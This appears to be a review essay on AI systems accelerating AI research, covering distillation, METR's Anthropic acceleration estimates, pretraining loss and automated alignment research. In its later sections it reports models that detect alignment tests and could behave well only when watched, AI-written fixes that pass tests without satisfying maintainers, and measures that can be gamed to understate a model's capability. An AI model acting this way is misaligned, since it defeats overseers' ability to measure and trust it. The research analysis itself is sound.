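With $\lambda = 1$, the student's target is the teacher itself. Suppose the original model chooses the correct answer from two options 40% of the time and the teacher does so 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the student's target is about 65%. If the rate had instead fallen from 60% in the original model to 40% in the teacher, the target would be about 35%, so the method also amplifies the teacher's mistakes. The method works if most of the teacher's changes are improvements, which the verifier had made likely here.

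With the same formula, Martin and colleagues' weather student did best at $\lambda = 1$, since probability forecasts should match the real frequencies. In a mathematics test, favouring the most likely answer raises the score as long as that answer is usually right.

A student model can also score nearly as well as a separate teacher model. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Ask to Distill*, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 4 billion. The researchers used no correct answers at this stage. They trained a copy of the student to write questions on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed, but the student already gave high probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. On six mathematics tests the student averaged 46.2, compared with 25.7 before training and 48.4 for the teacher, and it scored higher than the teacher on two of the tests.

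### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether training on checked answers gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that the model gains new abilities. During training, the model wrote longer answers, tried alternative approaches and began to check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. But it may already have done these things occasionally before this training.

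Rad and colleagues disagree. In their equations, a model that never produces a right answer to a question can't learn to answer it, so training can only change how often the model uses the methods it already has. They cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that such training mainly raises the chance of success on the first attempt. When both models get many attempts, the trained model may solve fewer problems than the original.

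Training can make a model more useful on a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would solve 96% of such problems on average and the trained model only 50%. The trained model has lost the ability to solve a problem that the original rarely solved, which is a milder version of the loss of rare events in model collapse.

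A higher test score alone doesn't show that a model learned something new from its training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so that gain must have come from something already in the model. The model may have seen the test before, since it could fill in the rest of 54.6% of the problems when given their first parts, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. Llama models also gained little from random rewards or got worse.

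However, the argument that training only sharpens existing ability is weaker for long problems, because a model may be able to do each step and still have almost no chance of completing the whole problem. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so a few hundred attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time.

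Rad and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it treats each question separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. In Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, GPT-J started below 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and close to zero on longer sums. After 16 rounds of STaR, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums with up to five digits, though hints during training had supplied some of the answers it couldn't find.

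## AI systems that do AI research

Training on checked answers improves a model through data. AI systems can also improve their successors by writing training software, running experiments and inventing training methods. A better training method can help the next model even if that model isn't trained on any of its predecessor's output.

Data remain important, however. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds for the largest models, much of what AI systems can contribute to their successors is still data, with the risks of synthetic data.

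### Experiments as grounding

Suppose an AI system proposes 50 changes to a training program and only one of them helps, but the system can't tell which. If its developers adopted all 50, the next model would probably be worse. If the system instead trains a small model with each change and measures the result, testing the bad ideas takes computing time, but they don't reach the next model. A system can therefore help build a better successor than it could have designed without testing.

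An AI system that does AI research benefits from running experiments because they measure how real neural networks behave, which it could not have known from its training data alone. Experiments also measure the size of an effect, as a thermometer measures temperature. Developers can run many experiments at once, while El Niño forecasters have to wait a year for another winter.

Errors in the test limit how far this works. Suppose a system tries 1,000 useless changes, and chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of half a point. The best change will appear to gain about 1.6 points. Repeating that experiment will expose the mistake, because the error was random. But if the test scores long answers too highly, every repetition will have the same error, and the next model will inherit the bias toward long answers.

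A score used to choose a method is a poor measure of how good that method is. The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* chose their methods by score, and one of their best methods brought no clear gain in production.

### How much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to study this process, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

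Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

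Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may reveal little about more complex work.

The acceleration may have a cause other than AI assistance. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and before coding agents were good enough to help much. Anthropic's may have doubled in late 2025 because the company began large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025, so the main disagreement is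 about what has kept progress fast since then.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose training compute and better software each used to add one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from software. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times.

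Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, in line with the estimate. However, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a larger role to computing. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses the formula

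$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute for experiments})^{0.45}.$$

With compute fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, since the compute used for experiments may have grown at a different rate.

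In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The 26% is Claude's share of the work, not of the progress. If people do as much as before and Claude's work is added to theirs, the total is only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what it would be otherwise. A tenfold increase in effective labour would therefore have to come mostly from AI's help with work that people lead. The estimate also relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If they overrate Claude's part, the estimated share will be too high, though the rise since February could still be real.

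Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa of METR argued that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. One reader replied that coding agents let people test more product ideas, but good ideas were about as rare as before.

### What falling loss can show

Pretraining loss is a measure closer to the training process. It shows how well a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that developers should therefore compare their progress by pretraining loss. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

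GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

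The curve doesn't show what caused the sudden fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Much of the fall would then come from this backlog, and the pace would slow once OpenAI had used it up.

The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of held-out code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, after GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts that it is. If AI systems wrote some of the held-out code, newer models might also predict it better partly because they had trained on similar AI-written code. This would resemble scoring an emulator against the simulator whose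 output it was trained on.

Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability rises about half as fast among open reasoning models with the same loss as it does at the open-model frontier.

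In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But Kaplan warns that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, the abilities an AI researcher needs.

### Reducing measured failures and judging proposals

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI systems are much better at some parts of alignment research than at others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

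In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, asked them to choose the better one in each pair, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

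One possible explanation is that AI systems make progress where they can measure results easily and reliably. An agent working on sycophancy can try a method, score the model and adjust, while a model choosing between two proposals has no result to learn from and has to rely on its existing knowledge.

These results are uncertain because there were few proposals. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 70%, so even the best model may have been guessing. If ten models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 58% on average. But the interval excludes the human score of 77%, so chance in the model's score is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless the human estimate is far off.

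Unclear labels would lower everyone's score. Suppose the 77% is how often two equally reliable experts agree, and that their mistakes are independent. Each expert would then be right about 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with such an expert 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. Noisy labels would therefore make the model look less accurate than it is, but the corrected gap of 23 points is larger than the measured one.

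Task length alone doesn't explain the results well. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person four minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. If length were the main difficulty, choosing between two proposals should be easier than carrying out a research project. But a good judge has to foresee how months of work would turn out, so length could still matter indirectly. Long projects also produce few results to learn from, which makes this indirect effect hard to separate from a lack of measurement.

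Other evidence for the measurement explanation comes from programming. METR's *Notes* (2026) describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's tests. The models had done better on what the tests measured than on what the maintainers wanted.

However, a good measure isn't always enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration in three measures of AI capability but none in a fourth, built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark also has clear scores, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. Progress may also depend on how often a model can consult a measure and whether its developers trained it to do so.

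The two alignment studies also differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of measurement. One tested agents that could run experiments, and the other single judgements about text. The first compared the agents' best methods with the researchers' ideas, so some of the agents' margin may have come from picking the best of many attempts. A better test would give the same agents the same alignment problem with and without access to the scores.

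The measures may also become less reliable. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, whose work appears in the same METR notes, used investigator agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looked fake. A method that lowers measured deception could therefore work by teaching a model to behave well when it notices a test, and developers would see the same improvement in the score as if the model had become less deceptive.

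### Whether the improvement can sustain itself

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. The question is whether this loop can accelerate without more compute.

In a simplified version, suppose that a 1% gain in capability adds $a$% to research labour, each 1% of labour adds $b$% to total effort, and each 1% of effort adds $c$% to capability. Each round's gain is then $abc$ times the last, so gains grow if $abc$ is above 1 and fade if it is below. With compute fixed, Tadepalli's formula gives $b = 0.55$, so $ac$ must exceed about 1.8 for gains to grow. If $a = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, the gains fade but add up to nearly six times the first. If $a$ is 2 instead, each gain is 10% larger than the last.

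One argument for sustained improvement is that the results of AI research are easy to test. Loss, unit tests and proof checkers provide quick feedback, and agents can use them at any hour. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson adds that progress has already roughly doubled through extra labour without reaching a compute limit, which counts against the view that compute is a strict bottleneck. That argument assumes that growth in compute has not accelerated, and it is weaker if Tadepalli is right about the compute for experiments.

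Davidson thinks it plausible that compute will limit progress later on. Some improvements may work only in very large models, so developers can't find them with small experiments. According to gw, outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves time for only a few tests at that scale each year. The table shows how the chance of finding at least one good idea depends on how many ideas a developer can test and what share of them are good.

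| Ideas tested | 2% are good | 10% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

A developer who can run 50 tests will probably succeed even with poor judgement, but one who can run only five depends heavily on choosing good ideas to test, which is closer to the skill that TASTE measures. Cheap experiments may therefore have compensated for poor judgement, which becomes a more serious weakness as experiments get more expensive. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this could change soon.

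Over-fitting to measures could also make a self-improvement loop look stronger than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover note that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Developers could therefore make a model look weaker than it is, and subtler tricks might be hard to detect. In a self-improvement loop, measures are more likely to overestimate ability, because the agents keep whatever raises the score.

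Developers can reduce that risk with new tests that the agents have never seen, but some qualities take longer to measure. Developers learn only through use whether people can maintain a program for years, or whether a model behaves well in unforeseen situations. Faster research doesn't shorten that wait, so a developer that builds a new model every few months may start the next one before learning what was wrong with the last.
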